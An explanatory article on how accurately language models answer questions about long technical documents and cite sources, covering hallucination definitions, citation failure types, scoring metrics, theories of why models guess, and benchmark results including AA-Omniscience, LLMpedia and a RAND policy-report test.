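# How reliable language models are on specialised technical documents, and how to check their answers and citations

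## What counts as a correct answer and a sound citation

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. This training also enables them to answer questions, and many people now use them on documents they don't have time to read in full, such as medical records, contracts, engineering reports and scientific papers. People often ask for references too, so that someone can check the answer. An answer may be factually wrong, or it may be true but misstate what the document says. A reference may not lead to any source, or it may lead to a real paper on some other point. Researchers have measured all of these failures, but they define them so differently that percentages from different studies often can't be compared.

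In an invented example, an analyst at a water company uploads a 150-page technical report on a regional pipe network to a chatbot. The analyst wants the share of treated water lost to leaks in 2024, the report's conclusion about the network's old cast-iron mains, and two published references that support the conclusion. The share is 23%, in a table on page 112. The conclusion is that the company should lower the water pressure before it replaces any pipes.

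### Where an answer comes from

The software first splits the report's text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about three-quarters of an English word per token. At 500 words a page, the report has 75,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens, which would make the same report about 94,000 to 125,000 tokens. The count matters because each model has a limit on how many tokens it can take in at once, called its context window.

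A model produces a closed-book answer from what it learned in training, without using the report or a search. This can work for facts that many texts repeat. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, gives the example of asking for the year of a court decision. If the case is obscure, the training data may hold little or nothing about it, and the model may still produce a realistic-sounding year. If the water company never published its report, a closed-book answer to the leakage question can only be a plausible number for networks of that kind, perhaps 20%, and the wording may not show this. The analyst's two references are especially at risk because, even with the report attached, the chatbot composes them from memory unless it searches the web or copies them from the report's bibliography.

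A grounded answer should rest only on a document or search result that the model has received. Even with the whole report in its context window, the model can mistakenly take 26% from the 2019 column of the table on page 112, or add a detail that appears nowhere in the text. The model may also not have received all of the report. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, the chatbot can analyse charts in a PDF attached directly to a chat, but may not automatically receive the images inside files saved to a project. If the 23% had appeared only in a chart, the answer could have depended on which way the user supplied the file.

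In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first searches the report, or a much larger collection, for passages that seem relevant to the question, and gives only those to the model. The answer can fail at this search step. The search may miss page 112 and instead return a line from the executive summary about losing "roughly a quarter". *Hallucination-Free?* tested a legal tool by asking for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool returned a real court order, probably because the order used the word "judge" often and the plaintiff's name was Luther.

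Commercial products mix these methods. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes how the software handles a single document when the model has a 128,000-token window. It places up to the first 110,000 tokens in the window and leaves the rest to a search index. The analyst's report fits if it is 100,000 tokens long, but if it is 125,000, the model can reach about the last 18 pages, where recommendations tend to appear, only through search. OpenAI also warns that this method suits specific questions but can struggle with summaries of very large documents, so the analyst is more likely to get a correct answer about the figure than about the conclusion.

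*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, separately scores answers from memory, from a supplied document and from web search, because a model that does well on one may not do well on the others.

### True, faithful, false, unverifiable

A statement is true if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with its source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test of faithfulness. Source passages P support a statement s if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s".

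Before applying the test, a grader may have to fill in a statement's missing context. "It was 23%" can't be checked until it is expanded to "the network lost 23% of its treated water to leaks in 2024". The grader may also have to reason from the source to the statement. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the grader has to do it and know that these three films make up the trilogy. Two careful graders could disagree about whether the source supports the statement.

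The test does not check whether P is correct. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately treat the quality of a source as a separate matter. Suppose the engineers who wrote the water report made a mistake, and the network really lost 27%. A chatbot that answers 23% is then faithful to the report but factually wrong, while one that answers 27% because it found a later correction on the web is correct but unfaithful to the report. Which answer is better depends on whether the analyst wanted to know what the report contains or how much water the network lost. For contracts and patient records, the answer usually has to follow the document. *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, a guide for people who build such tools, mentions medical instructions for one patient that depart from the usual guidelines, and a model that "corrected" those instructions would do harm.

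In its broad sense, hallucination means a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the supplied source. Some researchers define it more narrowly. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the word only for output that conflicts with the training data or the input. In one of their hypothetical examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games have taken place. The answer is out of date, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. In another, a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars. If the model answers "Paris", the answer is true, but they count it as a hallucination because it conflicts with the document.

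*Hallucination-Free?* counts a response as a hallucination if it is incorrect or cites a source that does not support it. The study also records looser uses of the term by legal publishers. An executive at Thomson Reuters appeared to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which could be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition shapes what a test measures, so the choice affects every resulting figure.

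False and unverifiable are also different verdicts. A statement is false if evidence contradicts it, and unverifiable if nobody can find evidence either way. Suppose the chatbot adds that the company's board approved the pressure plan in March, and neither the report nor any public record mentions a vote. A checker can fairly mark the statement as absent from the report but cannot call it false, since the board may well have voted.

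Graders sometimes treat contradicted answers and unverifiable answers as the same. Cheng and colleagues explain that the people who vetted the answer key for the memory test in FACTS used a single label, "inaccurate", for answers that reliable sources contradicted, answers on which they found nothing online, and answers in dispute. This is sensible for cleaning an answer key, because any doubt is a reason to repair or drop the question. A grader who applied the same label to the analyst's chatbot would count answers as errors just because public sources didn't cover them.

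### How a citation fails

"Hallucinated citation" also covers several kinds of failure. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) list references with wrong details, references that match no publication, and real references credited with content they do not contain. Dead links need a separate category. The table gives an example of each failure for the analyst's request. Every work in it is invented, but for the example, "Leakage after pressure reduction in twelve towns" by Okafor and Brandt (2016) counts as a real publication.

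| Failure | Invented example | What a check turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Harrow and Lindqvist (2019), "Burst rates under managed pressure" | No such work exists |
| Corrupted citation | Okafor and Bryant (2018), "Leakage after pressure reduction in twelve towns" | The paper exists, with another second author and another year |
| Dead link | A link to a regulator's page of leakage statistics | "Page not found" |
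| Unsupported citation | Okafor and Brandt (2016), every detail right, as the source for "lower pressure halves pipe bursts" | The paper measured leakage and did not count bursts |

Corrupted and fabricated citations can be hard to tell apart in practice. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, describes references with a valid identifier, such as the number a publisher assigns to an article, that leads to a different paper. Such a citation is corrupted if only the identifier is wrong, but fabricated if the title and authors don't match any real paper either. A reader who follows the identifier to a real paper may stop checking there and miss the fabrication.

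A dead link is ambiguous too, since the page may once have existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates stale links from hallucinated ones by looking for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The archive never saved some real pages, so a missing copy suggests that the link was invented but doesn't prove it.

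Unsupported citations are the hardest to spot because the statement can be true and the source real. *Hallucination-Free?* gives the example of a response that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*. The statement was true when the study appeared, and the case is real but has nothing to do with marriage. The study calls such a response misgrounded. It calls the same statement without a citation ungrounded, and treats it as incomplete because it makes no false claim about a source. Only someone who reads the case can tell that it doesn't support the statement. Rao and colleagues note a variant in which the model puts quotation marks around words that do not appear on the cited page.

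### What the scores count

Abstention means saying "I do not know" or "the document does not say" instead of answering. It is correct when the analyst asks for a 2025 leakage figure that the report does not give, but wrong when the analyst asks for the 2024 figure, which is on page 112.

Suppose that the analyst puts 100 questions to the chatbot, and that the report holds no answer to 25 of them. The chatbot gives 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and abstains 30 times. Of the abstentions, 20 fall on questions that the report cannot answer. The same performance yields all of these scores:

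| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 right out of 100 questions | 60% |
| Abstention rate | 30 out of 100 questions | 30% |
| Attempted accuracy | 60 right out of 70 answers given | 86% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 10 out of 100 | 10% |
| Wrong answers among answers given | 10 out of 70 | 14% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 10 out of 40 | 25% |
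| Accuracy, with proper abstentions counted as right | 80 out of 100 | 80% |

Published work uses several of these measures under overlapping names. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, call the 25% figure the hallucination rate. They define it as *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partly correct answers and *a* the number of abstentions. The formula leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to get a question right. A model with very few errors overall can therefore still have a high rate. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports accuracy as in the table's last row, and uses "hallucination" for answers given when the model should have abstained, of which the chatbot gave 5.

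A long reply makes many claims, so a grader can check each one against the report and give the share that the report supports. Grading by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers but also makes mistakes. The grader can also score the reply as a whole. In the supplied-document test of FACTS, an answer is "not accurate" if it contains even one unsupported claim. An answer too vague to meet the request is also "not accurate", since a model could otherwise earn a perfect score by claiming almost nothing. An all-pass score is similarly strict, because it is the share of tasks on which the answer meets every criterion on the grading list.

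These ways of counting can give very different error rates. If the chatbot's reply contains 20 statements, each 98% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. On average, 2% of the statements would be wrong, but about 33% of replies would contain at least one error. A grader who checks only the figure and the conclusion, two of the 20 statements, would mark about 4% of replies wrong. For an analyst who plans to paste the whole reply into a board paper, the relevant rate is 33%. Reducing it to 5% would require each statement to be right about 99.7% of the time.

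That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Errors may cluster, for instance when the search returns passages about another network and every statement based on them is wrong. In the extreme case, all the wrong statements are in 2% of the replies. If no reply had more than one error, 40% of replies would have one. The same rate per statement is compatible with any share between these two, so the analyst cannot work out from it alone how many replies are safe to use.

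### The kinds of evidence

Theory can explain why a program that learns to predict text would guess, and which scoring rules reward guessing, but it gives no error rate for any product. Tests with an answer key give an error rate for the questions in the test and the models that took it, but they reveal little about causes. Researchers look for causes by running experiments that vary one condition, such as a table's position in a report, and hold everything else fixed.

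Audits of published documents count the bad citations that authors, editors and lawyers missed, which no laboratory test can show. But an auditor seldom knows for certain how a bad citation arose, or how many others people caught before publication. Trials of checking methods measure how many errors a check finds and how many sound answers and citations it flags by mistake.

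## Why models guess: the theory, and tests of specialised knowledge without a document

Developers first train a chatbot's model to predict text (pretraining), then adjust it to answer questions helpfully and state fewer falsehoods (post-training). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. They also argue that post-training fails to remove these errors because most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know". *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

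### Writing valid text and recognising it

The argument about pretraining starts by comparing writing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Every plausible text belongs either to the set of valid texts, *V*, or to the set of errors, *E*. A language model assigns each text a probability. Its error rate *e* is the total probability it assigns to errors, which is the chance that a text it writes is wrong.

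For the judging task, half the test items are valid texts from the same source as the training text, and half are random picks from *E*. A language model can do this task without further training. Count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and as invalid otherwise. If *m* is the share of items that this rule misjudges, then

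*e* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the training source that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. The inequality holds for any model if the training source contains no errors, but it gives a useful lower bound only if δ and |*V*|/|*E*| are small.

The factor of two arises because errors make up half the test. An error above the threshold counts as a mistake in both tasks. It adds at least 1/|*E*| to *e*, because the model gives it at least that much probability, but only half of 1/|*E*| to *m*. The rule can also misclassify a valid text that falls below the threshold. The total probability the model gives to texts below the threshold is within δ of the training source's total. Valid texts can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's total, so the rest must fall on errors.

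Suppose the training text omits one person's birthday and the model always answers with a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects all of them. The rule is wrong only about the right date, which makes up half the test, so *m* is 1/2. No date's probability is above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the inequality, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

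A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which the inequality allows if δ is large enough. If half the training texts about birthdays give a date and half abstain, this model has a δ of 1/2, which is enough to cancel the floor. But whenever δ is above zero, the model could predict its training text better by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. Pretraining therefore pushes δ towards zero, which restores the floor.

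### Facts that appear once

The next step uses an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a model will have to state a fact that is missing from its training data. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthdays are mentioned only once there. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. A pretrained model imitates that source, so about 20% of the birthdays it writes will belong to such people, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

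Kalai and colleagues make this precise for what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and there is only one way to write it. Let *s* be the share of the *N* training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

*e* ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

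where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. They summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is about right for very large collections. With a billion examples and a δ of zero, the floor is 19%. With a million it is under 8%, and with ten thousand the correction exceeds *s* and there is no floor at all.

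Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations. Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once. They also raised δ by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the collection, which halved hallucination in some cases. Both results agree with the inequality, although the simulations were far simpler than training a commercial model.

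The theory suggests that specialised facts are at risk when they appear rarely in the training text. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them constantly. A date in an obituary or a decision in the notes of a town meeting may appear only once. The water company's leakage figure may also appear only once, if the company put the report online and nobody quoted it.

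### What a test rewards

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, so a model always does better by guessing than by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge to mark replies out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

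The researchers also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore rank o4-mini higher. But when both models were told to make their best guess because only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test was due to its abstentions rather than to less knowledge.

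A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has a chance *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − *t* reduces this to *p* − *t*, so answering pays only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

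Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that models can allow for it. They tested this on SimpleQA with four models in February 2026. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the penalty was not stated and 0.18 when it was. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too little. A user who tells a chatbot that a wrong answer is worse than no answer can therefore expect some effect, but not a reliable one.

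This shows that guessing raises scores on most tests. The evidence is weaker that the tests cause the guessing people see in products, since nobody has trained two otherwise identical commercial models, one for each scoring rule, and compared them.

### Objections to the theory

The inequality sets a minimum error rate only for calibrated models, and post-training can break calibration. Nobody can therefore use it to work out the error rate of a finished chatbot, and it doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, although some readers take it that way. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial counterexample, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, OpenAI also points out that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

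*Innovation* (2026) raises a different objection, that the theorem from which this work grew (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) treats a statement as true only if it appears in the source of the training text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks. The later version mostly avoids this problem because *E* can be any set of errors, including one that contains only falsehoods. It still assumes that the training source has no errors. Real training text has many, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to push error rates above the floor.

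For technical subjects, the more serious problem is the 2024 theorem's assumption that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, argue that this fails in science, where known results make some unseen statements much more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects, then checked the proposals against results newer than the training data. Models made more correct discoveries when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once. In their theory, a model that makes such discoveries also makes errors. If each plausible new statement has a 20% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will be wrong four times for every time it is right.

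This limits where the theory applies but does not refute it. A model may estimate the melting point of an unfamiliar compound quite well from similar compounds, but it cannot work out a patient's date of birth or the number of a court case that way.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rival explanation, which assumes that the model has seen every true fact. The model only has to tell those facts from everything else, but its memory is limited. Guo and Li prove that the model uses this memory most efficiently by accepting all the true facts with high confidence and some false ones with the same confidence. Forgetting some facts, or being mildly unsure about all of them, would be less efficient.

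Under Guo and Li's formula, a system that accepts every stored fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of false statements needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. With 7 bits per fact, it accepts 1 in 128 false statements. If there are 999 plausible false statements for every true one, it accepts about eight false ones for each true one. Halving that number takes one more bit per fact. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small models they trained on random strings, and in larger models they tuned on made-up identifiers and on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

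The two accounts can both be right. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes errors on facts that never appeared in training from errors on facts that appeared but did not fit into memory, and *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes the theories as complementary. The two theories differ on what abstention can achieve. Kalai and colleagues argue that better incentives would make models abstain where they now guess. If Guo and Li are right, a model that has run out of memory can't cut its false answers without also refusing some questions it could have answered correctly. Giving the model a document or a search tool gets around this limit, because the fact no longer has to fit in the model's memory.

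### Why references are a special case

Kalai and colleagues doubt that many references appear only once. Researchers publicise their work, so a paper's title tends to turn up on personal pages, in CVs, in databases and in other papers' bibliographies. Yet models are notorious for inventing references, and the floor does not explain these inventions. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself is the problem, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

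Guo and Li's account fits references better. A reference gives the author, year, title, journal, volume and pages in a fixed order, and the training text contains millions of examples, so a model learns the format easily. But the details themselves are close to random. A model could learn the rule that derives an ISBN's last digit from the other twelve, but no rule gives the digits that identify one book among a publisher's titles. Far more possible references look right than actually exist, which is the situation in which limited memory produces confident errors. When the analyst's chatbot cites "Harrow and Lindqvist (2019)", the correct format is no evidence that the paper exists. Researchers have tested how often models invent references when asked for them.

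Chatbots decline some questions and invent answers to others, possibly because some questions contain familiar names. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, reached its answers. They found signals that lead the model to decline questions by default, and others that respond to familiar names and suppress the refusal. When they artificially switched on the familiarity signals during a question about an unknown person, the model made up an answer.

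They also asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous image recognition paper that other people had written. They suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal, although it could not recall one of his papers. If this holds more generally, asking for papers by a leading expert could be riskier than asking for papers by someone obscure, because the model can recognise the expert's name without having stored the titles. The evidence comes from one small model of an earlier generation, so newer models may behave differently.

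### Expert questions from memory

Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience to measure knowledge and abstention together. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then removed or rewrote those that were ambiguous or too easy. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" counts as wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention.

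The models get no documents and no search. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. An LLM judge then grades the replies. The net score is

100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

for *c* correct, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions. A wrong answer therefore costs as much as a right one earns, which corresponds to a threshold *t* of 0.5. A lawyer or a doctor would probably want a model to be more than 50% sure before it answered.

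At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, by 1 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

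The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions that a model got right. Artificial Analysis highlights only the leading models on each measure, but most of the other figures can be calculated. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 it didn't get right, which is a hallucination rate of about 69%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the net score of 54 and the hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it can't have been above 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that means Argon got at most about 48% right.

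| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | about 59 | at most 48 |
| Wrong | 22 | about 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Partly right or no answer | 10 | about 37 | about 50 or more |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% | 4% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 | at most 46 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 2 | about 45 | at most 42 |

Between 22% and 24% of the answers Fable 5.1 gave were wrong. The 69%, which could be mistaken for that share, means that when the model did not have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one, despite the instruction to abstain. Argon hardly ever did this, but it left at least 20 more questions per hundred without a right answer. A user who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.1. For a user who can't check, a wrong answer is likely to do more harm than a missing one, so the last row of the table is more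 relevant. However, the models might have abstained more if they had been told about a 3-point penalty.

These rates do not carry over to ordinary professional questions, because the agent deliberately kept questions that models find hard. An easier set would give fewer errors. The scores are unlikely to reflect memorised test questions. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public questions and on the ones it keeps private, and the average difference was only 0.2 points.

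### An encyclopaedia from memory

A fixed set of questions covers only what its makers thought to ask. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models choose their own subjects. Working from memory, GPT-5-mini wrote an encyclopaedia article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles on the subjects that article linked to, and so on, until there were about a million articles.

They then took a sample of articles and had an LLM judge extract up to ten claims from each one. Software looked for evidence using only the name of the subject, so that the article could not influence the search. It fetched the Wikipedia page or, for subjects without one, pages from 133 selected websites. The judge marked each claim as confirmed, contradicted or unverifiable. Their September 2026 companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), gives the results by distance from the first article,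 with Wikipedia as the evidence:

| Links from the first article | Confirmed | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Subjects with a Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 84% |
| 6 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 51% |

The last column suggests that distance is a reasonable stand-in for obscurity. As subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed fell by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of that drop was matched by a rise in claims that nobody could check against the page. The share contradicted never rose above 2%. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B, which wrote smaller encyclopaedias, also had fewer confirmed claims on the less common subjects they chose.

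The same model, GPT-5-mini, abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, but an encyclopaedia article has no obvious place to write "I don't know". The model could have left out details it was unsure of, but readers could not have seen that it had. Long answers may therefore hide guesses that a short question would expose.

The judge, a small model (gpt-4.1-nano), may be unreliable. A human annotator reviewed 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind, and agreed with roughly nine in ten of the "confirmed" and "unverifiable" verdicts. The annotator counted 24 contradictions, compared with the judge's 33, so the contradicted share may be lower than the table shows.

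Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that there is just less evidence to check its claims against. One of their examples supports this. Of ten claims about the annual meeting of a society for computational linguistics, Wikipedia confirmed four and could not settle six, and a search of the selected websites then confirmed five of the six. But an invented detail about an obscure subject would also be unverifiable, since no source would mention it, and the theory predicts more invention where facts are rare. The error rate for subjects six links out could be anywhere from 1%, if all the unverifiable claims are true, to 44%, if all are false. For subjects one link out, the range is only 2% to 6%.

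## Tests that ask models to judge claims against a long report

With the water report attached, the analyst's chatbot no longer has to rely on memory, but it can still misread the report. Researchers can test for this by giving a model a document and a claim about it, and asking whether the claim is correct. People who know the document write or correct the claims and deliberately put errors in some of them, so the researchers know which claims are accurate.

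Claim tests check how well a model reads without requiring it to write. The model must choose one label, which software can compare with the answer key. In a free answer, it could skip a point it misread or describe it too vaguely for anyone to mark it wrong, and someone would have to grade the prose. But the claim also gives the model a hint about what to look for. A model that correctly rejects "the network lost 26% of its treated water in 2024" might still write 26% in its own summary, an error that open questions are more likely to reveal.

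*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tests models on new novels, so that they cannot rely on what they learned about the books in training. People who had read the novels wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differ only by an error about the same event or character. The model gets the whole book and one claim at a time, and earns credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. A model that always answered "true" would label half the claims correctly but score zero, and random guessing would score 25%. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of pairs right, on a task that human readers found easy. If its errors within a pair were independent, it labelled about 75% of single claims correctly.

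### RAND's test on policy reports

In April 2026, RAND, an American nonprofit that researches public policy, applied the format to technical reports in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had AI draft claims about published policy research, but it struggled to produce complex, high-quality ones, and they had to refine or correct much of its output.

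They sorted the claims into six categories of truthfulness instead of two. Their summary mentions four: unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferred reasoning and conflicting opinions. *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a ChatGPT-written post about the study in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, gives the other two as claims the report states explicitly and claims it contradicts. The post is a weak source, but these are the obvious two to complete the list. The table applies the six categories to the water report, supposing that an appendix records a dispute between the engineers and the fire service.

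| Category | Invented claim | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The network lost 23% of its treated water to leaks in 2024 | The same figure, on page 112 |
| Inferred | The network lost a smaller share in 2024 than in 2019 | 23% and 26%, which the reader has to compare |
| Partly inaccurate | The network lost 23% in 2024, and the company should replace its iron mains first | The same figure, but the opposite advice |
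| Conflicting opinions | Lower pressure would leave enough water for fire hydrants | The engineers agree and the fire service does not |
| Unsupported | The board approved the pressure plan in March | Nothing about a vote |
| Contradicted | The network lost 27% in 2024 | A different figure |

According to the newsletter post, RAND tested three systems. One used standard RAG, one used a long context window, and one used GraphRAG. Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED* describes GraphRAG as using an LLM to build and summarise a network of the people, places and other entities in the documents.

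Overall accuracy ranged from 48% to 54%. Abdurahaman and colleagues call the results preliminary and conclude that these baseline systems might need to be modified and tested further before they can reliably support high-stakes policy work.

The spread between the systems is too small to show which is best unless the test was large. With 240 claims, for example, the 95% margin of error on a score of 54% would be

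1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 240) ≈ 0.063

or about 6 points either way. The gap between 48% and 54% would be about 14 claims. Since all the systems judged the same claims, what matters is how often one was right where another was wrong. If that happened on more than about 50 of the 240 claims, a gap of 14 could easily be due to chance. Several claims about the same report may also stand or fall together, which would widen the margin further. RAND's result is therefore weak evidence for choosing GraphRAG over ordinary RAG, or either of them over a long context window. It is much better evidence that all three systems made many errors.

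### What the number of labels does to a score

RAND's best score was 54%, while guessing among six equally likely labels would get about 17%. On a true-or-false test, where guessing gets 50%, a score of 54% would be close to useless. RAND's best score covers 45% of the distance from 17% to 100%, which corresponds to 72% on a true-or-false test, since 72% covers the same share of the distance from 50% to 100%. The lowest score, 48%, corresponds to about 69%.

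Merging labels also counts some errors as correct. Suppose a system labels 54 of 100 claims correctly, and half of its 46 errors confuse "stated" with "inferred", or "unsupported" with "contradicted". If the grader uses only "true" and "not true", the score rises to 77%, although the system reads no better. Some of these errors are harmless to the analyst, who may not care whether the report states a fact or only implies it, but others are serious, such as calling the board vote false when the report does not mention one.

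The middle categories are also harder to define. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) notes that fact-checking organisations do not agree on how to divide truthfulness into categories, and that labels such as "half true" are ambiguous when a claim mixes true and false parts. But ambiguity may not explain all the errors. In *InFi-Check* (2026), models had to identify the type of error in a text. When the researchers merged the types into four broad groups, closed-source models still had low accuracy, particularly on errors in how sentences connect, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing.

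Besides guessing, another baseline is always choosing the most common label, which can score well if that label far outnumbers the others. Without knowing the mix of labels in RAND's test, a reader cannot tell how far 54% is above that baseline.

### Political claims and curated evidence

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, also with six labels, in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 models 6,137 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating, from "true" through "half true" to "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous), or answer "not enough information".

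According to DeVerna and colleagues, Hoes and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 judged PolitiFact claims correctly nearly 70% of the time when the only labels were true and false. But when it had to choose among all six PolitiFact labels, it recognised only 10% of the "true" claims and 47% of the "mostly true" ones.

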